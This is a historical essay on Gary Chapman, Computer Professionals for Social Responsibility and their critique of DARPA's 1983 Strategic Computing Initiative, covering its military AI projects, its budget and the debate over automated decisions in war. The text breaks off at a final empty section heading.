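# Gary Chapman's critique of DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative

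## DARPA's 1983 plan and its three military projects

Gary Chapman (1952–2010) was an American technology policy specialist who, from 1984 to 1991, led Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), a group of computer scientists concerned about the military uses of their field. He had served as a medic in the US Army Special Forces and was studying for a doctorate in political science at Stanford University when CPSR made him its first executive director. As director, he publicly criticised the Strategic Computing Initiative, a 1983 programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's sponsor of long-range research. DARPA aimed to build machine intelligence within ten years and demonstrate it in three military projects: a driverless vehicle, an assistant for combat pilots and a battle management system for the Navy.

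CPSR, which was slightly older than the programme, began in October 1981 as an electronic discussion group at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, California, where computer scientists shared their fears about nuclear war and the role of computers in strategic weapons. The members chose the name in June 1982 and incorporated in March 1983, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and later stopped funding. Gloria Duffy, recalling Chapman's career, writes that the founders worried about DARPA's programme in particular because it might bring artificial intelligence into nuclear weapons and their command and control, where a programming error could start a war by accident. Severo Ornstein, one of the founders, told *Communications of the ACM* that he had already settled on another candidate for director when Chapman insisted on an interview.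 The whole board then agreed to hire Chapman.

### DARPA, the universities and Japan

President Eisenhower created the agency, at first called ARPA, after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957. Its first task was to keep the armed services from pursuing rival space projects. During the 1960s it began funding promising research that nobody else would take to a proof of concept. It stayed small. In 1981 a staff of 147 managed $576.2 million, or nearly $8 million for each programme manager.

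DARPA's Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO) ran the federal government's largest research programme in computing and computer communications. Most of DARPA's computing money went to universities, with which it had close ties. Roland and Shiman quote a boast by Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence research at Carnegie Mellon University, that "the guys who ran IPTO were ourselves". Changes in DARPA's priorities therefore quickly affected academic computer science.

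In the autumn of 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a national effort to build new kinds of computers for artificial intelligence. Michael Dertouzos, the director of MIT's computer science laboratory, began warning company presidents and Pentagon advisers about it. Robert Kahn, the head of DARPA's computing office, used the Japanese spending plans to justify his first proposal for a new programme in September 1982. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, was less worried. He had visited Japan and thought its researchers were on the wrong path, but he later admitted to Roland and Shiman that he used the Japanese threat "unabashedly" in private talks with members of Congress. The tactic worked, and in April 1983 a senior aide to the House Armed Services Committee urged him to spend substantially more than the $50 million he was requesting for the first year. Japan's project helps explain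 when the money came, but it had little influence on the plan's technical content.

### Kahn, Cooper and the order of priorities

Kahn and Cooper agreed that the field was ready for a large investment but disagreed about how to justify it. Kahn wanted to pay for a broad "technology base" of better chips, faster machines and more capable software. He expected military uses to follow, though nobody could yet specify which ones. He liked to compare the work to the Lewis and Clark expedition, since explorers who could describe in advance what they would find would not need to go. Cooper had sounded out Congress and learned that a request for $600 or $700 million needed a visible return, so he wanted named applications, dates and milestones.

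Kahn's draft of May 1983 included three military applications as a partial concession to Cooper, but allotted them only $130.5 million of the $689 million proposed for the first phase. Cooper was still dissatisfied. When Kahn went into hospital later that year, Cooper told Lynn Conway, a chip design specialist newly arrived from Xerox, to rewrite the document. Kahn found the result "inflammatory" and agreed to supply the technical timelines only if the report carried no author's name.

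The rewriting reversed the logic of the programme. In Kahn's version, better chips made better computers possible, these made machine intelligence possible, and applications came last. The final version started with the applications, whose needs determined what the researchers developing the underlying technology had to deliver. Roland and Shiman point out that the managers of the three projects therefore had to design systems around technology that did not exist yet and might not arrive on schedule. The change also had a political effect, because anyone who opened the plan to learn what the research was for read about military machines on the first page, even though most of the money still went to general research.

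### Layers, schedule and budget

DARPA's *Strategic Computing*, dated 28 October 1983, opens its case with a story about a radar that was supposed to track aircraft through any manoeuvre. The other side, which owned the same model, sent in four aircraft together and had them split in different directions as they came over the horizon. The radar's computer aimed at the midpoint between them until it had lost all four. Programmers at home needed several days to correct the fault. DARPA concluded that computers with fixed logic would fail more and more often as battles became faster and less predictable, and that the remedy was machines that could adapt.

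The work was to proceed in layers:

- infrastructure, meaning networks, research computers and services for making chips quickly
- microelectronics, in silicon and in gallium arsenide, a semiconductor that withstands radiation
- computer architecture, above all machines in which many processors work in parallel
- "intelligent functions", of which vision, speech, natural language and expert systems came first
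- the three military applications, chosen so that all three armed services took part

The timelines ran from 1984 to 1993. DARPA budgeted $50 million for fiscal year 1984, $95 million for 1985 and $150 million for 1986, and left the later years open. Of that $295 million, $48 million, or about 16 per cent, was for the applications and $159 million, or 54 per cent, was for the technology base. Spending on applications was to rise towards the end of the decade. The plan's executive summary puts the total for the first five years at about $600 million, but its chapter on management puts it at about $500 million, so the total is less certain than later accounts suggest.

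### What the three projects were to do

The Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV) was to receive a goal, plan a route from a digital map, and drive there using its own sensors and computers. DARPA described a reconnaissance vehicle that could cross up to 50 km of open country at up to 60 km/h, identify objects at its destination and report back. Its vision software was to handle simple terrain by 1986, match landmarks to a map by 1988, cope with complex terrain by 1990 and carry out reconnaissance in changing surroundings by 1992.

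The schedule below lists the test for each year. It comes from *Developing Technologies for Army Autonomous Land Vehicles* (1985), by the Army engineers Leighty and Lane, so it shows the targets as they stood two years into the programme.

| Year | Course | Top speed | What the vehicle had to manage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 2 km of paved road | 10 km/h | Follow a preset route, forwards only, with no obstacles |
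| 1986 | 5 km of road | 20 km/h | Steer round fixed objects that were small compared with the road's width |
| 1987 | 5 km of open desert | 5 km/h | Plan its own route and classify soil and ground cover |
| 1988 | 20 km through a road network | 20 km/h | Navigate by landmarks, update its map, leave the road to avoid obstacles |
| 1989 | 20 km of desert with obstacles | 10 km/h | Find a new route when the way was blocked |
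| 1990 | 20 km of woodland, and 50 km of paved and unpaved roads | 50 km/h | Plan a route with several goals |

DARPA described an experiment in which a university robot found its way down a corridor with obstacles but needed 15 minutes of computing for every metre. To do the same at 60 km/h, a vehicle would have to analyse each metre about 15,000 times faster, and outdoor scenes are harder to analyse than corridors. The computers also had to fit into 6 to 15 cubic feet and use less than a kilowatt of power.

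The Pilot's Associate was meant to relieve combat pilots of routine work. It would monitor the power, electrical and hydraulic systems, detect early signs of a malfunction, offer tactical advice drawn from more experienced pilots and, if the pilot had told it to, adjust the controls after damage to a wing. Pilots would talk to it in cockpits where noise could reach 115 decibels. DARPA's speech targets therefore began with recognizing 100 words from one known speaker in severe noise by 1986, and moved on to connected speech from any speaker, with a 200-word vocabulary, by 1989.

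The naval battle management system was meant for the commander of an aircraft carrier group. It would display the battle area, list the enemy's possible intentions in order of likelihood, propose courses of action and simulate the outcome of each. The commander would choose one, and the system would write and distribute the operation plan. Its language software was to understand paragraph-length intelligence reports about air threats by 1988, hold a conversation about planning by 1990, and serve several users at once by 1993.

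### Expert systems and the size of the leap

All three projects depended on expert systems, programs that draw conclusions by applying many if-then rules taken from human specialists. A very small one, invented here for a ship's air defence, might have three rules:

1. If an aircraft does not answer the identification signal, classify it as unidentified.
2. If an unidentified aircraft is flying towards the ship, classify it as a possible threat.
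3. If a possible threat is within 100 km, advise the commander to send up a fighter.

Suppose the radar reports a silent aircraft 80 km away and approaching. The first rule applies, or "fires", and the program records that the aircraft is unidentified. This triggers the second rule, whose conclusion triggers the third. If the commander asks why, the program can list the three rules it used. A specialist can add a fourth rule, for instance about airliners on scheduled routes, without rewriting the rest. Without that rule, the program will give the same advice about an airliner with a broken transmitter as about a bomber.

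DARPA gave figures both for the systems of the day and for those it needed, which makes it possible to work out the ratios.

| Measure | In 1983 | Needed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, land vehicle | 2,000 on average | 6,500 | about 3 |
| Rules fired per second, land vehicle | 50–100 | 7,000 | 70–140 |
| Instructions per second, vehicle vision | 30–40 million | 10–100 billion | 250–3,300 |
| Rules, naval battle management | 2,000 on average | 20,000 | 10 |
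| Rules, general goal for expert systems | 2,000 on average | 30,000 | 15 |
| Rules fired per second, general goal | 50–100 | 12,000 | 120–240 |

DARPA warned that rules per second were only a rough basis for comparison, because later rules would be more complex than existing ones. It gave a still higher figure for the vehicle's long-range vision goals, a trillion operations per second, when affordable machines performed fewer than 100 million.

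Increasing the number of rules may have been harder than increasing the speed. Engineers could hope to gain speed from parallel processors, but people had to supply the rules one at a time. In the Defense Science Board's *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984), a panel of Pentagon advisers wrote that each rule had cost about $1,000 until recently. At that price, the 20,000 rules for the naval system would have cost $20 million, compared with the $48 million that DARPA had set aside for all three applications over three years.

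### The case for military applications

The panel was a task force under Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel prize-winning geneticist. Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon's head of research, had set it up in January 1983 to look for military uses of the new technology, and DARPA paid for the study. Its members called the choice of three specific problems "absolutely right", since a concrete task drives research and gives a standard for measuring it. They also argued that industry would not do this work unaided, because the risks were high, returns would be slow and a company would find it hard to keep the profits to itself. They answered the objection that the armed forces had not asked for such machines by arguing that air power, radar and nuclear weapons had also begun with the technology. Their list of promising uses included the three projects, electronic warfare, missile defence, warfare simulation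 and logistics.

The Defense Science Board task force supported Strategic Computing but warned that it was "a technology development plan, not a weapon plan", and that it would produce demonstrations, not equipment fit for service. The task force wrote that nobody knew exactly how to achieve the vision, speech or grasp of a changing battle that the projects required. A laboratory demonstration might use 100 rules and take a day to respond, while a life-or-death use in the field would need 10,000 rules and an answer within a second. Roland and Shiman report that two members went further and doubted that artificial intelligence was ready. They were Robert Everett, president of the defence research company MITRE, and Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's System/360 computers. Brooks feared that it would waste a generation of the best young scientists. These reservations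 deserve some weight because DARPA itself had paid for the study.

### Autonomous attack, missile defence and SDI

The task force's statement that this was not a weapon plan is accurate about the budget but fits less well with the document's introduction. There DARPA wrote that, in place of simple guided missiles, "we might launch completely autonomous land, sea, and air vehicles" on far-ranging "reconnaissance and attack missions". Later in the document, it listed weapons delivery among the possible uses of the land vehicle, and cruise missiles and fire-and-forget weapons among the uses of its vision software. None of these was a funded project, but DARPA itself said the research could lead to them.

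In a second passage, DARPA wrote that defence against nuclear missiles would require such fast reactions that "almost complete reliance will have to be placed on automated systems". It added that the factors affecting the decisions would be very complex and unpredictable. DARPA presented this as an extreme case of the need for better computers, but CPSR's members, who answered the plan with a written assessment in 1984, took it as a reason not to hand such decisions to computers at all.

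The mention of missile defence also encouraged people to confuse Strategic Computing with the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the missile defence programme that President Reagan had announced on 23 March 1983 and the press called Star Wars. SDI was a separate programme with its own office, which took over about $1.6 billion of existing missile defence research and received $400 million in new money. Strategic Computing began with $50 million and stayed within DARPA. Cooper and DeLauer privately doubted that SDI could work.

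The confusion was understandable. Cooper presented Strategic Computing to Congress three weeks after Reagan's speech, and he later said that he had named both programmes. In 1984 the work on gallium arsenide moved from one to the other. Some critics suspected that DARPA's budget concealed part of the cost of SDI. Roland and Shiman call the evidence for a link "circumstantial but impressive", but they document shared technology and officials, not a hidden budget. In the plan itself, DARPA had listed missile defence among the uses for the hardware and software of its naval battle management system.

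## CPSR's 1984 assessment and the replies to it

CPSR answered DARPA's plan with a short critique by three of its founding members, who all worked at Xerox's Palo Alto research centre. Severo Ornstein had worked early in his career on SAGE, the Air Force's computerised air defence system. Brian Smith was CPSR's first president, and Lucy Suchman co-directed its Palo Alto chapter. The critique quotes a newspaper report of 26 April 1984, so they must have finished it after that date. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020), a history of CPSR, cites a version in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* of December 1984. *Communications of the ACM*, the journal of the main American computing society, printed the critique in February 1985, and the magazine *Computers and People* reprinted that version in its May–June issue.

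Chapman did not write the assessment. Only its three authors signed it, and neither Finn and DuPont nor Duffy connects him with the text. He may well have promoted its argument. Duffy, who then ran the Ploughshares Fund, recalls that he asked her for a grant in 1983–84 for CPSR's first projects, on computing and the military, and that he spoke and wrote tirelessly on the subject, but she does not mention the assessment.

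CPSR's members had debated whether to argue that military computing was wrong or that it would not work. Smith strongly favoured the technical case, and the assessment follows his preference. The authors objected to automated decisions in critical military situations. They wrote that they did not object to the technology base or to military projects as such, and they called AI a powerful and important technology. Roland and Shiman describe CPSR's critique as a campaign against "killer robots", which does not fit this text, though it may fit what CPSR's members said elsewhere.

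### A false sense of security

CPSR's 1984 assessment began with three trends in modern warfare. Weapons were becoming more powerful, planning was moving further from execution in time and space, and the pace of war was increasing. An error could therefore do more damage, pass through larger and more indirect systems of command, and spread before anyone could correct it. The United States and the Soviet Union already had forces that could destroy both countries in less than an hour.

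DARPA had started from much the same observations. By the authors' summary, it reasoned that neither existing computers nor unaided people could cope with such battles, so the armed forces needed better computers. The authors rejected that conclusion because it assumes that some machine can do the job. In a fast nuclear crisis, they wrote, there might be no way to make reliable decisions, "with computers or with humans". They argued that a plan promising such decisions would give policymakers and the public a false sense of security and distract them from a "profoundly human political problem".

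This claim is about the situation, so it would hold for the computers of any year. However, the authors offered it only as a possibility and did not try to prove it. They gave little evidence that anyone had been lulled into false confidence, apart from one remark by DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, at a Senate hearing.

Cooper had made DARPA's case to the House Armed Services Committee in March 1984. *Strategic Computing in Electronic News 3/19/84* (Newman, 1984) is a copy of a trade newspaper's report of the testimony, posted to an online discussion group. Cooper repeated the plan's complaint about inflexible computers and promised "adaptive, intelligent computers" with up to 10,000 times the power of existing machines. He said they would simulate the consequences of each course of action, leaving commanders free to think about larger strategic issues. CPSR's assessment cites the same newspaper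 report, so it was responding to Cooper's case. CPSR doubted his view that unpredictability was a defect engineers could remove.

### Common sense and unforeseen events

CPSR based its doubt on an argument about common sense. It wrote that when you direct a friend to your house, you do not explain what to do about fallen trees, accidents or flat tyres. You rely on your friend's general experience, and neither of you knows beforehand which part of it the journey will require. Only one of the argument's five premises depends on the technology of 1984.

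| Premise | What kind of claim it is |
|---|---|
| Common sense draws on an enormous background of experience, in unpredictable ways | About human reasoning |
| This undermines any attempt to write common-sense knowledge down as explicit rules | A limit in principle on codified knowledge |
| Current expert systems have less common sense than a small child | About the technology of 1984 |
| Any computer system, with or without AI, can respond appropriately only to a limited range of situations | A limit in principle on all computers |
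| War is unpredictable | About war, and DARPA agreed |

CPSR concluded in its 1984 assessment that unanticipated events were liable to trigger "anomalous reactions" in military AI systems, and that in war such events would occur at the worst moments.

An invented example shows why extra rules or speed need not help. Suppose a naval battle management system is watching a rival fleet during a crisis in which nobody has yet fired. Three of its rules are:

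1. If warships leave port at short notice, classify the movement as a dispersal.
2. If a fleet is dispersing and aircraft leave nearby bases within the same hour, rank "preparing to attack" as the most likely intention.
3. If that intention ranks first and the fleet is within missile range, advise the commander to prepare a strike.

An undersea earthquake triggers a tsunami warning on the rival's coast. Captains take their ships out to deep water, where the wave will do less harm, and pilots fly their aircraft inland. All three rules fire as their authors intended, and the system advises the commander to prepare a strike. An officer who had heard about the earthquake on the news would probably connect it to the ship and aircraft movements, even if no instructor had ever mentioned earthquakes.

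A computer 100 times faster would give the same bad advice sooner. Extra rules help only if somebody thinks of the right ones. After the event, a programmer can add a rule that a tsunami warning cancels the first inference, but that rule would not cover a typhoon or a fire in an ammunition depot, and a real attacker could use a tsunami warning as cover. A general rule, such as "if there is a harmless explanation, do not assume an attack", would work only if the program could recognise harmless explanations, which it cannot do. A rule that passes unfamiliar situations to a human would not fire, because these facts fit a familiar pattern perfectly.

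Some AI researchers shared this doubt about scale. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University raised it at the field's 1984 conference in Austin, Texas, in a panel discussion that McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (1985). He complained that people looked at a few working systems and assumed that all they needed was "more of the same". He parodied them with the words "Let's run 30,000 rules". DARPA had set the same number as its general goal for expert systems. Chandrasekaran blamed weak theories of knowledge and of how to use it. He expected research to improve them, so he did not treat the problem as permanent.

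The assessment is most convincing as an argument against hand-written rules. Its broader claim about every possible computer system goes further than the reasons given for it. Nobody can list common-sense knowledge in advance, but a machine might still acquire it in another way. People also misjudge unfamiliar situations, so the practical question is whether a machine would do worse than a person under the same pressure. Cooper's promise of adaptive machines addressed the right difficulty, but he did not explain to the committee how a machine would recognise that an unlisted fact was relevant.

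### Testing short of war

CPSR's 1984 assessment, as printed in *Communications of the ACM* and *Computers and People*, does not discuss testing. The argument that nobody could test such a system comes from CPSR's campaign against SDI, the separate missile defence programme. Finn and DuPont trace it to 1987 material for training CPSR's speakers, who were to explain that nobody could make software of that complexity trustworthy and that an unexpected form of attack might still defeat it. David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from SDI's advisory panel in 1985, agreed that the programme could not reach its goals, though he did not share all of CPSR's objections to computing in nuclear weapons research.

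The argument applies only partly to Strategic Computing. Engineers could test the driverless vehicle by sending it down a road, and DARPA had planned a harder course for each year. They could test much of the Pilot's Associate in a simulator. The naval system was harder to test because it had to judge an enemy's intentions. A simulated battle contains only the kinds of events its designers thought of, so the program in the example could pass every exercise and still misread the tsunami.

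This is a limit in principle on what testing can show, so faster hardware does not remove it. It applies to human commanders too, since no exercise reproduces a nuclear crisis. But commanders bring experience from outside the exercise, so the argument again depends on common sense. Cooper did not address the problem in the testimony the newspaper reported. He said machines could use simulation to predict the results of military action, which raises the further question of how anyone would check the predictions.

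### Automated decisions in a nuclear crisis

The authors took their evidence about people and machines from the American missile warning system. Its designers had deliberately made it oversensitive, and it regularly reported attacks that were not happening. A moonrise caused one false alarm and a flock of geese another. A failing chip put random numbers into a message about the number of incoming missiles. An operator once mounted a training tape on the wrong drive, and the system treated a simulated attack as real. Staff dealt with most false alarms routinely, but several set off the early stages of a full alert. The authors argued that the main protection had been people with judgement and common sense, who had so far always had enough time to intervene.

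This evidence, which covers the record up to 1984, supports the modest conclusion that people should stay in charge and have time to think. It does not show that machines must always be worse than people. A human mistake caused the training tape alarm, and the authors did not compare how often people and computers make mistakes.

CPSR also overstated DARPA's intentions. It wrote that the plan promoted the view that machines could largely, if not totally, replace people in critical decisions, including control of strategic weapons. To support the claim about strategic weapons, it quoted DARPA's passage on automated missile defence, which is about shooting missiles down, not launching them. In the naval project, the commander was to choose among the options. Pentagon officials likewise told Congress that "men and computers will operate as collaborators" in controlling weapons.

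The promise of collaboration answers the charge for the naval system, at least on paper, but not for missile defence, where DARPA itself expected events to move too fast for people. It also does not address the case of a commander who formally makes the decision but has two minutes and no other source of information.

The assessment's most vivid evidence came from a Senate hearing in April 1984. Cooper appeared with George Keyworth, President Reagan's science adviser, and James Abrahamson, the director of SDI. They acknowledged that a space laser meant to hit Soviet missiles soon after launch might have to fire before the White House could decide, and that a computer might have to make the decision. Senator Paul Tsongas suggested running the *Star Wars* robot R2-D2 for president. Senator Joseph Biden asked whether an error might provoke the Soviets into a real attack. When he began to suppose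 that the president had made a mistake, Cooper interrupted, "We might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake." Biden replied that he did not want Cooper running the programme.

The authors inferred that Cooper believed computers could take over critical decisions and correct human judgement. Roland and Shiman give reasons to doubt this. Cooper shared the senators' distrust of SDI but was trying to defend the president's policy. He grew irritated, dismissed their question as hypothetical and accused Biden of turning the hearing into a "carnival". A retort made in irritation is weak evidence of what DARPA planned. It does support the worry about false security, because a senior official had told the Senate that technology might prevent presidential error. Cooper also did not answer Biden's question about provoking an attack.

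### Military direction of research

The assessment also describes how DARPA intended to direct computer science by tying research goals to military needs, holding researchers to strict timetables and choosing projects that would pull the technology forward. It contrasts this with letting researchers follow their own course, but does not develop an argument against DARPA's approach.

Ron Newman, who had posted the report of Cooper's testimony, made the objection more explicit. He argued that defenders of DARPA's computing research used to say the military and civilian industry wanted the same things, but Cooper was now asking for machines "specifically aimed at critical military applications". A note signed KIL, inserted in the same posting, called this a non sequitur because earlier research on image understanding had also had military targets, and civilian industry could still use the results.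 KIL thought the military had only become bolder in expressing its own importance. This is a good reply to the claim that military research has no civilian value, but it does not address who should choose what scientists work on.

In July 1985, five months after the critics' piece, *Communications of the ACM* published a longer and friendlier article by Mark Stefik, who worked at the same Xerox centre as the critics. *Strategic Computing at DARPA* (Stefik, 1985) placed the programme in the history of the agency's support for computer science. According to the abstract, DARPA had traditionally spent only about 10 per cent of its budget on the field, but this made it the largest single source of computer science funding in the United States. The journal summed up the article's verdict by calling the programme "ambitious, flawed by overscheduling perhaps and problems of definition, but basically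 sound".

Stefik's verdict that the programme was overscheduled and poorly defined gave the critics some support, though DARPA could correct those faults by moving dates and rewriting goals. The verdict does not settle their main objection, since a programme can be sound as research and still produce systems that nobody should trust in a nuclear crisis. Either side can also use DARPA's dominance in funding as evidence. Finn and DuPont cite Stefik for the hope that the programme could change computer science for generations, and remark that CPSR feared exactly this.

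Most of the profession sided with Stefik or at least applied for the programme's funding. Roland and Shiman quote a participant at a 1985 conference who judged the programme already a success because "We've got the money." They also report that CPSR's opposition had raised the programme's standing in the Pentagon. Jon Jacky, a critic of the programme, reviewed the dispute in a 1987 book that Chapman co-edited. In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, a later introduction to his writings, Jacky calls the Defense Department's responses "blustering" and accuses sympathetic computer scientists of evasion. These are an opponent's descriptions, but the testimony and the verdict in *Communications of the ACM* do leave the question of unforeseen events largely unanswered.

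### Fear of a collapse in AI research

The panel in Austin had met to discuss a different danger, that exaggerated hopes would ruin the field. Drew McDermott of Yale asked his colleagues to imagine that within five years Strategic Computing "collapses miserably as autonomous vehicles fail to roll". In his worst case, Japan's Fifth Generation project also led nowhere, every start-up failed, and researchers hurriedly renamed their projects because nobody would fund anything connected with AI. Some people were already calling this an "AI Winter". McDermott thought even a milder version was unlikely, but he wanted researchers to discipline themselves and educate the public to prevent it.

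Ornstein, Smith and Suchman had made a related complaint that the desire for research money led AI researchers to make promises they could not keep, such as fully automatic translation, which many people in the 1950s had expected soon. They also wrote that when programs failed to reason or understand, researchers tended to redefine those words to fit what the programs did. Roger Schank, also of Yale, told the audience that a colleague had warned him ten years earlier that he was promising too much. Schank had replied that he could do what he promised in ten years, but he now admitted, "I haven't done them."

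In another exchange, an audience member asked for examples of successful expert systems other than R1, a program that configured computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who had developed R1, named several but admitted that he did not know how much their owners used some of them. He still doubted that disappointment would end research funding, because he thought sponsors who found that a system made mistakes would simply become better informed.

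Ronald Ohlander, speaking for DARPA, said that the officials in charge were "pretty level-headed" and did not expect more than the technology could deliver. He predicted many failures, but also enough important successes to keep the government interested. During his roughly three years at the Naval Electronic Systems Command, practically every computing project he looked at had run into trouble, yet the government had kept buying such systems. This was a reasonable answer to Drew McDermott, who was concerned about whether the money would last. It was less reassuring to CPSR, because a sponsor can absorb the cost of a late or failed project, but a commander may be unable to recover from a system that fails in a nuclear crisis.

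## Chapman's case against the programme, 1984 to 1991

Chapman often argued from the point of view of the soldiers who would have to fight alongside the new machines. His main study, "Airland Battle Doctrine", appeared in two parts in the *CPSR Newsletter* (Fall 1985 and Winter 1986). He returned to the subject in Fall 1987 with "Thinking About 'Autonomous' Weapons". The Italian computer scientist Diego Latella quotes both articles at length in *Remembering Gary* (2011), a memorial talk for his friend.

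In 1987 Chapman and David Bellin also published *Computers in Battle: Will They Work?*, a collection of essays. According to the contents list in the RISKS Forum Digest (1987), an online bulletin about computer failures, Chapman wrote "The New Generation of High-Technology Weapons", Jon Jacky wrote the chapter on Strategic Computing, and Clark Thomborson wrote the one on military funding of computer science. Jacky (1989), in *Computer enhancements of warfare*, recommended the book to an online group as "quite partisan" but "extremely thoroughly researched", and admitted that he had contributed to it. The RISKS Forum's *Summary of RISKS Volume 1* (1986) lists only two contributions from Chapman, one on SDI and one on the physicist Freeman Dyson.

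### Why the Pentagon wanted machines in place of soldiers

*Arguments For*, part of a Stanford University student project, draws on Chapman's newsletter writing to explain the Pentagon's motives. He quoted General William Westmoreland, the former US commander in Vietnam, who was confident that Americans would welcome inventions that "replace wherever possible the man with the machine". Deaths in unpopular wars had been politically damaging. The Soviet Union and its allies also had two or three times as many of some conventional weapons as NATO, but Soviet computing was five to seven years behind, so American planners preferred to compete on technology. Recruits were becoming scarcer too, as the number of males aged 15 to 19 in the United States had fallen from about 10.7 million in 1980 to about 8.6 million.

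Chapman objected that this policy left soldiers "at the mercy of the reliability of complex high technology weapons systems" and gave them less control over their own fate. The objection is fair for troops who follow a robot scout into an ambush it missed, but it does not apply to a robot that goes alone, because no soldier then depends on it. The Stanford project's *Conclusion* calls the casualty argument "difficult to counter" and gives the example of robots that could fight or clear contamination on ground made deadly by nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The Gulf War of 1991 strengthened the military's case. *Computers as substitute soldiers?*, a column in *Communications of the ACM*, says the war encouraged the belief that electronics could defeat a large army "with small friendly losses".

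Chapman's evidence from Vietnam concerned the people being bombed. American forces had used electronic sensors to find targets and computers to analyse the signals. He reported an argument that both were unreliable, and that this contributed significantly to the tonnage of bombs dropped on Southeast Asia, three times what all the powers together had dropped in the Second World War. He also cited studies from the National War College, a Pentagon school for senior officers. They found that crews who bombed from great height, identifying targets only by coordinates and electronic information, tended towards "over-killing", and that people who killed at a distance were more willing to call in heavy firepower.

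The bomb tonnage is weak evidence, since the length of the war and its commanders' choices also affected it. The War College finding is more useful, but it is about distance, so it would apply equally to artillery or a fully crewed bomber. Extending it to autonomous weapons requires assuming that an officer who sends out a machine and never sees the target will behave like a bomber crew. That is plausible, though a more accurate machine might need fewer bombs.

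The military's other main argument was speed. Schwartz reported in the trade press that Pentagon officials told Congress in 1984 to expect "wars by computer", which the side with the better technology would win. Speed matters most in defence against missiles. If a ship's radar picks up a missile 6 km away, flying at 300 metres per second, the crew has 20 seconds. A land robot on patrol, by contrast, can usually stop and ask for instructions. Chapman expected the new systems to "increase the complexity, confusion and destructiveness of war". There is some logic to this, because if both sides buy faster machines, neither gains time to think.

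The Stanford students named one case as the failure of an autonomous weapon: the shooting down of an Iranian airliner in July 1988 by the USS *Vincennes*, a cruiser with the computerised Aegis air defence system. However, the ship's captain gave the order to fire, so the case is less an example of a machine acting alone than of people having to decide within minutes from what a computer shows them.

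### Managing a battle by computer

AirLand Battle was the US Army's doctrine of the 1980s for defeating a larger enemy. According to Latella's summary of Chapman's study, it relied on soldiers using their own initiative when events departed from the plan, and on computerised weapons and intelligence to make up for their smaller numbers. Strategic Computing by then included a battle management system for the Army as well as the one for the Navy. Chapman called "battle management" an oxymoron, and he compared the Army's descriptions of AirLand Battle to advertisements that promise small companies the advantages of large ones if they buy a computer.

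Chapman thought highly automated and fast-moving systems would turn most soldiers into "either bystanders or casualties". If so, the Army would lose the initiative on which its doctrine depended. He reminded officers that no battle plan survives contact with the enemy, which he called the first lesson taught at West Point.

One of Chapman's technical examples was automatic target recognition, in which a program picks out enemy vehicles from sensor images. He complained that the process depended on "a series of 'ifs' chained together". Errors in such a chain compound. Suppose a program has to detect an object, separate it from the background, recognise it as a tank, work out whose tank it is and decide whether to attack it first. If each step is right 90 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, the program gets all five right only 59 per cent of the time. With 98 per cent accuracy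 at each step, it gets all five right 90 per cent of the time, so engineers could answer this objection by making each step more accurate.

Chapman also disagreed with Brian McCune, an AI researcher who had written that AI systems, unlike humans, were good at handling "the myriad details of complex situations" found in war. Chapman replied that most AI researchers had succeeded only in fields where the variables stayed within a well-understood range. McCune had a commercial interest. *The Divided Mind of…* (1987), a magazine article by the journalist David Beers about AI researchers in Silicon Valley, reported that McCune's company, Advanced Decision Systems, was working on the electronic brain of the Autonomous Land Vehicle. McCune was right that a computer can follow thousands of objects without tiring. But Chapman's concern, like that of the 1984 assessment, was with events that nobody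 had described to the computer, a problem that better parts would not have solved.

Chapman was less careful about General Electric, whose researchers were designing a battle management system to cope with "missing or contradictory information". He wrote that a computer able to produce useful analyses with missing information "will truly be a marvel". Programs of the time already did this in a small way. Like doctors, Stanford's expert system for infectious diseases could suggest a treatment before all the laboratory results were in. It did so by attaching a degree of certainty to each conclusion. War is harder because an enemy, unlike an infection, chooses what to conceal and what to fake, a difficulty Chapman's joke leaves out.

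Chapman summed up his objection with a remark by the computer scientist Alan Perlis that good work in AI automates what people know how to do, not what they would like to know how to do. Chapman argued that nobody knew how to manage a modern battle, so "automating our ignorance of how to cope with war" would bring more disaster. Like the common-sense argument in the 1984 assessment, this argument is more convincing against hand-written rules than against programs that learn. But a learning program would still need examples, and there have been very few nuclear crises or large modern battles to learn from.

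### Vehicles that choose their own targets

Chapman's example of a machine that might kill on its own initiative came from outside the programme. When Beers interviewed him, Chapman took a publicity photograph from his desk. It showed the Robotic Ranger, an experimental four-wheeled vehicle made by the Grumman Corporation, with two bazooka-like barrels and a video camera. According to the caption, the vehicle would have "autonomous target acquisition" and be able to tell friend from foe. Chapman took this to mean that the machine would decide who the enemy was and then destroy the target. Grumman's representatives answered that a person at the other end of a three-kilometre optical fibre could override the robot's decision.

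Grumman's answer shows that the Ranger was not wholly independent, but an override protects people less than a rule requiring approval. With an override, the weapon fires unless the operator stops it in time, so someone may die if the operator looks away for ten seconds. Under an approval rule, the same lapse would only mean a missed target, because the weapon does not fire until someone presses a button.

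The land vehicle in Strategic Computing was a different machine, which DARPA had specified for reconnaissance. Latella therefore goes too far in describing the programme's vehicles as having combat missions, although DARPA did mention attack missions in the introduction to its plan. Chapman's argument applies to what the research might lead to, and he had some evidence for it. Beers quotes an Army request for munitions that would search for armoured vehicles and choose among them without outside help. The Army expected such a weapon to "approach human intelligence in this area".

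The Stanford project's *Conclusion* cites Chapman's estimate that the Pentagon spent more than $300 million a year on developing autonomous weapons. This is more than twice the roughly $140 million that Beers reports for all of Strategic Computing in 1986. The estimate must therefore include much work by the separate armed services, and it cannot be used to measure DARPA's programme.

The Pilot's Associate is less prominent in the criticism. Latella lists it among the devices that Chapman and CPSR warned about, and adds that it was meant to take control if the pilot fainted under strong acceleration. That function is easy to defend on its own, because an unconscious pilot cannot exercise judgement and the plane would otherwise crash. The Associate's advice on tactics and targets raises Chapman's worry more directly, because a busy pilot may accept it without checking.

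### Who answers for a killing

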